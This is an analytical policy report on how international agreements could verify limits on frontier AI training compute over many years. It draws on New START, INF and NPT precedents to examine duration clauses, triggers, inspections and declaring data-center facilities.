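# Long-term verification commitments for frontier AI training compute: how to design them and judge whether they will last

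## What states would promise, and why time makes the promise hard to keep

Several research groups have proposed that states agree to limit, or at least declare, the largest computing jobs that companies and governments run to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The groups fear that very capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, and they observe that no state will hold back for long if it suspects that its rival is not doing the same. A state that signed would have to let others check its data centers for years, perhaps decades.

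No international agreement limits training compute today. The United States and China have opened a dialogue on advanced AI, but in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named its subjects as warnings about serious incidents and the exchange of testing practices, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. Designers of a compute commitment therefore work from drafts, a young technical literature and the record of nuclear arms control.

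### Operations, chips and thresholds

An AI model is essentially a very large table of numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the model on one example after another and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Developers train a single model on thousands of connected AI chips, each of which performs many operations in parallel. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip.

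A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a training run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can state this limit either as a total number of operations, in FLOP, or as the speed at which chips perform them, in FLOP/s. An inspector can work out a site's maximum speed in one visit by counting the chips and looking up what each can do, but a total builds up over weeks or months, so no single visit will reveal it.

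An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in training, and a real run might get 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, but would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. All three figures come from actual proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten found four with stated thresholds, and the level at which training becomes forbidden ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft the parties adopt therefore determines whether a site of 10,000 chips could break the agreement within days or could hardly break it alone.

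### Why compute is the thing to verify

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably check whether a finished model is dangerous, even for their own models. (The brief gives the views of the board's members, not those of the UN.) Checking models directly would be better, but without a reliable way to do so, the board turns to compute for five reasons. First, frontier training, which produces the most capable models of the day, needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, compute is detectable because it requires large buildings full of hardware. Third, it is excludable, because a chip sits in one place and its maker can decline to sell it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Fourth, it is easy to quantify. Fifth, few firms supply it, and according to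 the board, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. A monitoring system that covered a handful of factories could track nearly every new AI chip from the day it was made.

Detectability needs the most qualification of the five reasons. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts (some 10,000 H100-equivalents), because sites of that size need conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling units at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and an installation with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10,000 figure from a single open analysis, and they acknowledge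 that intelligence agencies may do better. They also do not rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner worked hard to conceal it.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain and relying less on searching for secret buildings. This works well for chips not yet made, but less well for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million of the chips already sold could remain unaccounted for after a serious effort to trace their owners.

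MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for a model's capability. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the nonprofit where both wrote the report, and it favours an international halt to advanced AI.) The proxy is imperfect for at least two reasons. Developers get more capability from the same compute as data and algorithms improve, so a cap on training compute would not stop progress even if it were below the levels in common use (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Developers can also use compute after the main training run, either to train the model further or to let the finished model work longer on each problem, and a limit on the main run does not cover this.

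Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a compute limit is their second choice. They would prefer a rule that permits development only where the developer has shown it to be safe, but they think the science of AI safety is too immature to support one. That seems a fair reason to use compute. However, inspectors who confirm that a developer has kept to a compute limit have confirmed only that, and the limit provides less safety each year it stays unchanged.

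### Three promises

A state that joins an agreement on training compute makes three promises, which discussions of verification tend to conflate. First, it promises to limit or declare its training runs. Second, it promises to open its designated facilities (the sites it has declared under the agreement) to inspection by the other party, an international organization or both. Third, it promises to keep accepting inspection for years, including under governments that did not negotiate the agreement.

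Unlike the limit and the inspection rights, the promise to continue has no obvious article of its own in a treaty. It depends on the duration clause, the withdrawal clause and the habits of the people who run the inspections, and it can fail while the limit is still in the treaty text.

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could inspect the other's bases at short notice, and received data declarations twice a year and notifications when missiles moved or changed status. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. But it did not withdraw from the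 treaty, and it repeatedly said it would respect the caps. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States still had high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. It could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads, and it thought Russia might have exceeded that limit by a small number for parts of the year. This is one party's account of the other's conduct, but it is not alarmist. The department said that renewed inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty, and it did not find that the violations threatened US national security.

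The United States had lost the ability to check Russia's warhead declarations on site. During an inspection, Russia had to declare how many warheads sat on each missile at the base, and the American team then chose one missile and counted its warheads. National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence sources) cannot supply that count alone.

A state that kept its promise to limit training but stopped admitting inspectors would probably leave its rivals with less evidence of compliance than Russia left the United States. Even without inspectors, the United States could watch silos, submarines and bombers, and a few dozen extra warheads would not have changed the balance between two arsenals of that size. A satellite image of a data center shows the building, its cooling plant and perhaps its power lines. It gives very little information about whether the chips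 were used over the last month to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, and a single forbidden run may be enough to matter.

### Found early enough to matter

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. For a commitment that must last, the definition should also cover when violations are detected, because proof that a rival finished a forbidden training run last spring is of little use. Verification here means justified confidence that the inspecting body would find a violation early enough for the other parties to respond.

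The idea is old in arms control. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a 1989 US assessment of how to verify the START treaty, a forerunner of New START. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures in time. For AI, Gan's condition is that the delay before detection plus the delay before the response takes effect must be shorter than the time the violator needs.

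The time between a state's decision to break or leave the agreement and its completion of the forbidden training run is usually called breakout time. Gan models something close to it, the number of months a trailing state needs to overtake a rival that has paused. In his illustrative example, that number halves over two years of full compliance because both sides keep adding chips. Inspections frequent enough to give ample warning in the first year could therefore be too infrequent to give any by the third.

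Early detection depends on a second idea, continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record of where monitored items are and what was done with them. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirms that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Between visits, the agency maintains the record with seals, cameras and similar devices, which *Containment and surveillance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes as the classic technical means of doing so. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge* (2014) treats confidence in the record as a matter of degree that depends, among other things, on how long ago someone took the measurement, on surveillance since then, and on whether the information is authentic.

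Scher and Thiergart propose the same pattern for AI chips. Inspectors first establish where the chips are, and then cameras or devices on the chips monitor them. The first verified count of chips and equipment is the baseline inventory, and inspectors compare every later count with it.

After a gap in monitoring, it is easier to account for the chips than to establish how they were used. Suppose the cameras at a site of 10,000 H100s fail for a month. Inspectors can return and find all 10,000 chips in their racks, but on the round numbers above, a month is long enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless another trustworthy record survives, such as logs that inspectors can test, they may never learn what the chips ran that month. The State Department had a similar problem when the Russian declarations stopped, because it no longer had a treaty baseline from which to judge the number of warheads.

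### How time wears the promises down

An obligation can expire without anyone breaking it. New START had a term of ten years and allowed one extension of five, which the parties used. It expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally, and Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that no legally binding curbs remained on either side's strategic weapons. Finke finds that the literature on AI limits has paid little attention to how those limits would end, because the first proposals naturally concentrated on the restrictions.

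Facilities also change use, and data centers do so far more easily than missile bases. Most chips that run finished AI models can also train new ones, as MIRI notes, so an owner could switch a site declared for serving customers to training without adding any machines. Owners also extend buildings, replace chips after a few years and sell the old ones. All of these changes are ordinary business, and hardware could drop out of the record during any of them.

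The agreement's numbers will also go out of date, because they are based on the technology of the year they were written. If a given capability comes to need less compute, smaller sites can produce it, closer to the sizes that satellites cannot pick out, and chips that nobody thought worth monitoring begin to matter. MIRI expects that states will have to adjust what qualifies as AI compute for this reason. An inspection ten years in could go exactly to plan and still confirm something that no longer matters.

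Governments also change their minds, often for reasons unrelated to the weapons or the chips. Putin cited Western support for Ukraine as his reason for keeping American inspectors out. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Donald Trump told the *New York Times* a month before the treaty lapsed that "if it expires, it expires", and he wanted a better agreement that would include China. Finke expects opinions on AI to change faster than opinions in most other fields, since each generation of models may shift a state's view of the dangers and benefits. States will therefore want a way out before they sign, and every way out weakens the other side's assurance that inspections will continue.

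### What a designer has to settle

The work falls into a rough order, because each decision limits the ones after it.

1. Decide how long each obligation lasts and what ends it. The end may be a fixed date, set by a sunset clause, or a specified event that the parties can check, which makes the duty a conditional obligation. The limit on training and the duty to admit inspectors need not end together.
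2. Decide which sites become designated facilities, and complete the baseline inventory before chips have time to disappear.
3. Write the rules for a change of facility status, the category (operating, powered off, converted, closed) that fixes how closely inspectors watch a site. Chips that leave one category must arrive, on the record, in another.
4. Choose how the inspecting body will check the training compute that a site has used, as distinct from what it could use. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the technical methods still needed years of research, though they thought physical access for inspectors could often stand in for them.
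5. Arrange for thresholds, chip definitions, equipment and staff to change over the life of the agreement without a fresh negotiation each time.
6. Draft the terms of exit so that a state which leaves does so slowly and in plain sight, and the others have time to respond.
7. Ask whether the governments concerned would sign the result, and whether their successors would stay. A design that passes every technical test and fails here has to go back to the first step, usually for shorter terms or less intrusive checks.

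## Setting how long each obligation lasts and what ends it

An agreement on training compute would contain at least four obligations, and they need not end together. States would have to keep training runs within a limit, admit inspectors, report their sites, chips and large runs, and keep records such as logs of what a data center's machines did. The length of one obligation can limit the usefulness of another. If a state may delete its logs after six months, inspectors with a twenty-year right of entry can still look back only six months on each visit.

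Negotiators have five main ways to end an obligation. The examples below come from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles; New START; the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states renounce nuclear weapons; and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme.

| How the obligation ends | If the parties do nothing | Example |
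|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | It ends on the set date | INF inspections |
| Renewable term | It ends, because renewal needs a decision | New START |
| Indefinite duration with reviews | It continues, even after a failed review | NPT since 1995 |
| Staged expiry | Its parts end on successive dates | Iran nuclear deal |
| End tied to a condition | It continues until the condition is met | INF gate monitoring, in part |

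The middle column matters more than the labels because a government that has lost interest in an agreement can let a renewable term expire by doing nothing, but it has to act openly to leave an indefinite one.

### A permanent ban with temporary inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had three years to destroy the longer-range missiles and 18 months to destroy the rest. The ban was of "unlimited duration", but either side could withdraw on six months' notice (treaty text, Reagan Library, 1987).

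The right to inspect lasted 13 years, from when the treaty took effect in June 1988 until mid-2001. Each side could visit the other's missile bases and support sites 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and ten times a year for the last five, or about 185 times in all. Each side also had to update its data every six months for as long as the treaty lasted. After mid-2001, the ban and the reports continued, but neither side could check them on site.

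A falling inspection quota suits a ban like the INF Treaty's. Once both sides had destroyed their missiles, inspectors no longer had to count a changing stock and mostly had to confirm that no missiles had come back. Under a compute limit, states would keep adding chips, so a designer who copied the INF schedule would cut inspections just as the warning time in Gan's illustration shrank.

The two countries also monitored the vehicles leaving each other's factories. The Soviet Union could still legally build a missile with a stage that looked from the outside like one from a banned missile, and it assembled these missiles at Votkinsk, near the Urals. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for 13 years and checked every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). The United States had no comparable assembly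 line, so the Soviets got the right to monitor a former missile plant, the Hercules works at Magna, Utah. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved there in June 1988 and examined every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*).

Both sides would lose the right to monitor the factory gates early if, after the treaty's second year, neither assembled a missile that could be confused with a banned one for 12 consecutive months. They would regain the right if assembly resumed. The American monitors stayed for 13 years, so this apparently never happened. The clause is sensible because it keeps monitors in place only while the activity that requires them continues. But only the Soviet Union had such an assembly line, so only it could meet the condition. Once the monitors had left, the United States would have needed another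 way to learn that the line was running again.

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty arose after its inspections had ended. In October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing Russian noncompliance as a key factor. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, both countries suspended their participation that day, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Each side had accused the other of violations. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues report in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that the treaty's own commission could not settle the accusations. They think such disputes become harder to resolve once they are public, and they advise states to raise them early and in private.

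The treaty's terms give reason to doubt that it failed because the inspections stopped, although the order of events fits that explanation. The American complaint concerned a cruise missile, and the gate monitors were there to look for ballistic ones. The quota inspections covered listed bases and support sites but not missile factories, and nobody had a right to visit an unlisted place. Ten more years of the same inspections could easily have missed the missile, though they might have caught it, since the listed sites included test ranges. The ban also outlived the inspections by 18 years, longer than the inspections had lasted.

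It seems safe to conclude only that, when suspicion arose, the United States had no right under the treaty to inspect and had to rely on its own intelligence and a commission that could not resolve the dispute. If the treaty had covered compute, the United States would have had even less evidence.

### One date for everything

New START set the same term for nearly all its obligations, including the caps, inspections and data exchanges. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011. Article XIV, in the text in NTI's *New START Treaty*, set a ten-year term and a single five-year extension.

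The United States and Russia agreed to extend New START on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). Inspections had already stopped by then. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but they took place for about nine of its fifteen years. Data exchange ended when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and only the caps on weapons lasted the full term.

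On 22 September 2025, Russia offered to keep New START's central limits for one more year, but Washington did not respond. On the eve of the treaty's expiry, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Trump considered real arms control impossible without China, and Beijing had refused to take part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). When the treaty lapsed in February 2026, the two sides reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked, according to Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first leaders' talks on nuclear arms control since the expiry, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported that they announced no concrete agreement.

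The duration clause allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, so anything further required a new treaty or an informal pledge. A second extension option would probably have gone unused, though. An informal pledge was on offer for more than four months, and the United States did not accept it. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said after the expiry that an extension would not have benefited the United States "even if we could have legally extended the treaty".

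The clause made leaving easy. To withdraw before the end of the term, the United States would have had to send a notice naming the extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests, then wait three months. In February 2026 it only had to let the treaty expire. The clause also set the date of that decision fifteen years in advance, and the date fell during the war in Ukraine, after more than five years without inspectors.

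### From 25 years to no end date

The NPT also began with a fixed term, a compromise between negotiators who disagreed about how long it should last. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) traces the compromise to the Eighteen-Nation Committee that drafted the treaty. The treaty took effect in 1970, and 25 years later a conference was to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether it would continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods" (Article X, as read out by the president of the NPT Review and Extension Conference, 1995).

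That wording let the conference decide how long the treaty would continue but gave it no option to end the treaty at once. Under New START, by contrast, either party could end the treaty by declining to extend it.

A majority of the parties could extend the NPT indefinitely, but they wanted consensus on so large a decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. Some states could therefore bargain over their support. The Arab states, led by Egypt, would agree only in return for commitments to bring more countries into the treaty and to address Israel's nuclear weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. In May 1995 the conference adopted a package containing the indefinite extension, a list of principles and objectives, a resolution on the Middle East, and a stronger review process with a conference every five years.

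The NPT review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed text, each deadlocked over a single regional issue (Iran in 2026), according to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. The treaty remains in force, but experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) think each failure reduces its legitimacy.

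Indefinite duration therefore protected the NPT from a bad year in world politics, as its supporters wanted, but it weakened the bargaining power of states that were unhappy with the nuclear powers. Those states could threaten to withhold an extension in 1995, and since then they have only been able to block the final document at review conferences.

A compute agreement could not copy this arrangement without changes. A state that renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT in 1970 is renouncing much the same thing today, but a threshold in FLOP becomes outdated. If three reviews of a compute agreement deadlocked in a row, the treaty would remain in force, but its threshold could be more than ten years old.

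### Why governments like short terms

Most international agreements have an end date. In *The Continent of International Law* (2020), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports that in a random sample from the United Nations' register of treaties, more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a termination date. This casts some doubt on the common view that a state proves its commitment by binding itself permanently.

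Koremenos attributes finite terms to uncertainty about how an agreement will distribute its gains. When states cannot foresee this, a long commitment is risky, and a finite term works as insurance. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states choose finite terms more often as uncertainty and their aversion to risk increase, and less often as such terms become more burdensome. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports tests on 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, about 60% of which faced high uncertainty of this kind, and finds strong support for the link between uncertainty and finite terms.

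Koremenos's clearest case is coffee. In 1962 exporting countries had to divide export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. Koremenos argues that the fight over shares would have been intractable without an end date, which let every state accept its quota for a few years and then bargain again. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. She also thinks the United States would quite likely have refused to join an agreement with no end date.

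Compute raises the same problem. A state that leads in chips would like to freeze today's proportions, while a state that expects to catch up would not. Neither knows what AI capabilities a given amount of compute will produce in five years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. If Koremenos is right, governments will insist on a finite term for at least the numerical limits, and they may never sign a draft without one.

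Her work gives weaker support for a finite term as a safety measure. She asks which terms states choose and whether cooperation continues, and she advises readers to judge a series of agreements as a whole. That is reasonable when a lapse can be repaired. If a coffee agreement expires a year before the next one starts, prices may fall for a year. But a state can train a forbidden model during a gap between compute agreements, and the new agreement will not undo that training.

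Inspection rights sometimes lapse between one treaty and the next. START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011. For those 14 months, neither side had a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces. Nothing terrible followed, but a gap that long in a compute agreement would leave ample time for an uninspected training run.

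*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that an agreement's duration depends on the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate, as well as on uncertainty. Compute negotiators would start with almost no such setting, so the durations chosen in well-established fields may be a poor guide to what they would choose.

### The trouble with a known last day

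The standard objection to an end date, drawn from game theory, is that the incentive to comply weakens as the date approaches. Suppose a state keeps an agreement because it values its rival's restraint and would lose that restraint if it cheated. It would lose ten years of restraint by cheating with ten years left, but almost nothing by cheating with three months left.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden training run is worth as much to a state as three years of its rival's restraint. In a ten-year agreement, cheating becomes worthwhile at the end of year seven, when only three years of restraint remain. The rival will expect the agreement to collapse then, so year seven becomes the real end date. That makes cheating worthwhile from the end of year four, and by the same step from the end of year one. Taken literally, this reasoning, called backward induction, implies that an agreement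 with a known last day never starts.

Slow detection and response make violations near the end of an agreement harder to deter. If inspectors need three months to find a violation and the other parties need six months to respond, a state that cheats in the final nine months will face no response before the agreement expires.

An expiry date on compute limits creates a further problem even if no one cheats. Before the limits expire, a state can lawfully buy chips, build data centers and connect power so that it is ready to train the day after. The training run might then take only weeks. Each side would see the other preparing and would have reason to start early.

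In practice, states have kept to arms limits better than the theory predicts. Russia knew from 2021 that New START could not be extended again, and it stopped admitting inspectors and sending data. But the State Department saw no large breach of the caps, and Russia offered to prolong them. The United States and the Soviet Union also observed SALT II, a 1979 agreement that was never ratified, for as long as each thought the other was doing so, though Mayhew and colleagues note that this arrangement broke down in the mid-1980s.

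This is only modestly reassuring for compute commitments, because the temptation central to the argument was small for Russia and would be far larger for a state that could soon carry out a forbidden training run.

The usual reply is to let the parties renew the agreement, so that cheating also puts the extension at risk. In the example above, a state with two years left would normally cheat, because two years of restraint are worth less to it than the run. If it also has an even chance of a ten-year extension, which it would forfeit by cheating, it expects to lose seven years of restraint (two plus half of ten) and has reason to comply. This works only while renewal is still available and likely. New START was extended once, in 2021, and after that the parties could no longer count on a second extension.

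The timing of renewal also matters, because a decision two days before expiry leaves everyone preparing for the agreement to lapse. One remedy is to overlap the terms. Suppose inspections run for five years and the parties can restore the full five years at the end of each year. If one party refuses, four years of inspections remain, and the others have that long to respond. Similarly, a clause could keep the old inspections going until those under a new agreement start. New START was to end early if a successor replaced it, but it had no clause keeping it in force until a late successor was ready.

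A third reply is to let monitoring outlast the limit. If inspectors keep their access for a year or two after the limit expires, a state that cheated in the last months cannot count on the expiry to hide it. Inspectors would also see what each side does once the limit is gone, which may reduce the rush to start first. The INF Treaty did the opposite, since its limit outlasted its inspections. Governments may refuse to admit inspectors when there is no longer a limit to inspect, but they may be more willing if the access covers only logs and chips from the period of the limit.

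None of these replies deals with lawful preparation, though staged expiry partly does. If the threshold rose in steps, say from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and later to 10²⁶, a party would gain less by being first on any one day, and the parties could stop raising it if something went wrong.

### Ending a duty when something happens

Nobody can dispute an end date, but it has no connection with the danger, so many proposals tie obligations to events instead. In Koremenos's account, the coffee agreements ended because the problem had gone away. Prices had steadied, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. Parties to an AI agreement might hope for a similar ending, in which they lift the limit because it is no longer needed.

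A conditional obligation is only as reliable as its trigger, the event that starts or ends it. Both sides must be able to observe the event, and neither should be able to easily cause, prevent or fake it. The agreement must also name the body that decides whether the event has happened and state what applies until that body decides.

The INF Treaty set a good end condition for one small obligation. Up to six times a year, each side could ask the other to slide open the roofs of its shelters for road-mobile long-range missiles and leave the missiles in view of satellites. This right would end when a treaty on strategic arms took effect or after three years, whichever came first. A treaty takes effect through an exchange of documents, so both sides can observe it and neither can fake it. But either side can delay it, which is why the right also had a three-year cap. START I did not take effect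 until 1994, so the right ended under the cap in 1991. The cap prevented an endless obligation but left a gap of about three years. When monitoring is important, reaching the time limit should extend the obligation rather than end it.

**"Until it can be done safely."** Several proposals would lift a ban once a condition like this is met. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews one that would prohibit development above an unacceptable level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". This is a sound statement of purpose, but on its own it fails all three tests for a trigger. Safety is a judgment about a system's future behaviour, and researchers do not agree on how to make it. The state with the most to gain from resuming would produce most of the evidence. If each state decides for itself, the ban ends when the least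 cautious one chooses to resume, and if all must agree, the most cautious one can keep it in force indefinitely.

Negotiators could clarify the phrase by adding a procedure that names a panel, specifies in advance what kinds of evidence it will accept, sets a voting rule and keeps the limit in force until the panel decides. The scientific question would still be open, but the parties would know whose answer counted. Scher and Thiergart's preferred rule, under which a developer must first show that a model is safe, would need the same kind of procedure.

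The trigger can be a **capability finding**, a test result such as evidence that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. This is more concrete than safety, but a party can manipulate it. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a test's wording can substantially alter a model's score. A developer who wants a low score has reason not to look for the best wording. They also quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which does not think current evaluations can certify a system as safe.

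They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who observes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from building a weapon. This supports relaxing a duty after a failed test only if the test is honest, and a developer can fail a test on purpose much more easily than pass one. In an agreement between rivals, a passed test is therefore the better trigger, and it should add duties. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. If both sides agreed on such a trial in advance and named the body to run it, it would come close to passing all three tests, though it would be slow and its subject is hazardous.

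An agreement could use a **chip count** as a trigger, requiring extra inspections once a state holds more than some number of H100-equivalents, or relaxing them when it holds fewer. Both sides can observe the count if inspectors have access, and the inspecting body is the natural one to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. The weak point is that a state might manipulate the count by spreading chips across small sites, moving them abroad or leaving them out of its declaration, and even a serious search might not find them all. The parties would also have to agree how many H100s a new chip is worth.

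A chip count is safest as a trigger when reaching it adds monitoring. A state that hides chips to stay below the trigger avoids the extra inspections, but the ordinary ones continue and may still find the chips. If a low count ends inspections altogether, hiding chips also removes the inspectors who could find them. The clause on the Votkinsk gates had the same flaw in a milder form.

### The conditional AI safety treaty and other proposed triggers

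Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a conditional AI safety treaty, has two triggers. The first is a compute threshold, above which training would lead to audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

The division of labour is sound because compute is used only to select who gets a closer look, and the harder judgment comes afterwards. But the proposals in the review put the threshold at which regulation starts anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

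The pause is the less certain half. It depends on a finding of risk, which has the same problems as other test results, and that finding comes from a network of institutes that mostly belong to national governments. If the American institute found a Chinese model too risky, or the reverse, the developer's government might well reject the finding. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on that list, and a pause that binds China would need a body in which China has a seat.

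Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and observe that states do not request formal challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. They therefore propose a different use for triggers, in which anomalies in computing activity start an inspection automatically and no state has to accuse another. Monitors would look for these anomalies in power-grid data, semiconductor exports, patterns of cloud use and data that operators volunteer.

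This rule does unusually well on the test of naming a decision-maker, because the parties would settle it in advance and a new international organization would apply it. The trigger is hard to calibrate, and its proposers acknowledge that they have not yet done so. A new commercial service could raise power use as sharply as a forbidden training run, so a trigger sensitive enough to catch the run would also lead to inspections at many innocent sites. A state that knew the rule could also raise its load gradually to stay below the trigger.

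Schwab's comparison of treaties, from the same Uppsala University research event in April 2026, deals only with trigger mechanisms. She asks whether nuclear agreements follow a design of their own and whether it could transfer to AI, which she says cannot be adequately inspected by physical means. She covers agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons since 1963 that at least one of the United States, Russia and China signed. These are the right agreements for learning what great powers have been willing to accept, but a weaker basis for judging which triggers would work on AI, because the parties could usually point to something physical, such as a missile, a test explosion or a stock of chemicals.

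### Terms for a compute agreement

The precedents support different terms for the four obligations. For the limit, the duty to stay below whatever threshold is in force could be indefinite, so that it would not expire through inaction as New START did. The threshold itself could last two or three years, which would give governments the flexibility that Koremenos expects them to demand. If they failed to agree on a new threshold, the old one would stay in force. It would grow looser as algorithms improved, but that is better than having no threshold.

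The right to inspect should last somewhat longer than the limit. A rolling five-year term seems the best compromise between an indefinite right, which governments may refuse, and a fixed one, which risks the last-day problem. The frequency of inspections should depend on how many chips a state holds, rather than decline on a set schedule. A condition may trigger more inspections, but no condition that a single party controls should end them.

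Reporting costs little and intrudes less than inspection, so the obligation to report can have no end date, as in the INF Treaty. But reports are worth much less when nobody can check them, so a designer should not count on them to replace inspections.

The retention period for each log should start on the day a machine creates it, not the day the treaty takes effect, and should be longer than the longest likely interruption in inspections. New START inspections stopped in 2020 and did not resume before the treaty expired, so a period of one or two years would be far too short for a similar break. Operators will object to storing detailed logs for so long, partly because of the cost and partly because the logs could reveal how they train their models. They could keep the full logs on their own premises and give the inspecting body only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code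 that will no longer match the log if anyone alters it. Inspectors who returned after six years could then at least check whether the logs were the ones the operator had committed to at the time.

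## Choosing and declaring the facilities to be monitored

A right to inspect is of little use until the parties agree which buildings it covers. Under designation, each state gives the inspecting body a list of the sites that hold more than an agreed number of AI chips, and inspectors check those sites instead of searching the whole country. The agreement also forbids clusters of that size anywhere else. If inspectors find 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, and that exceeds the agreed number, the state has already broken the agreement. The inspectors do not have to establish what the chips were running, which may be impossible by then.

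Inspectors still need to search for hidden sites after states list their facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared compute from confirming that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only the compute that states choose to show them.

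The most complete text to test is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²² FLOP. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with those two states as its only members at first, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

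### How small a cluster to declare

The draft requires states to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, measured by computing capacity or by memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building therefore exceed the limit, even if they are not connected.

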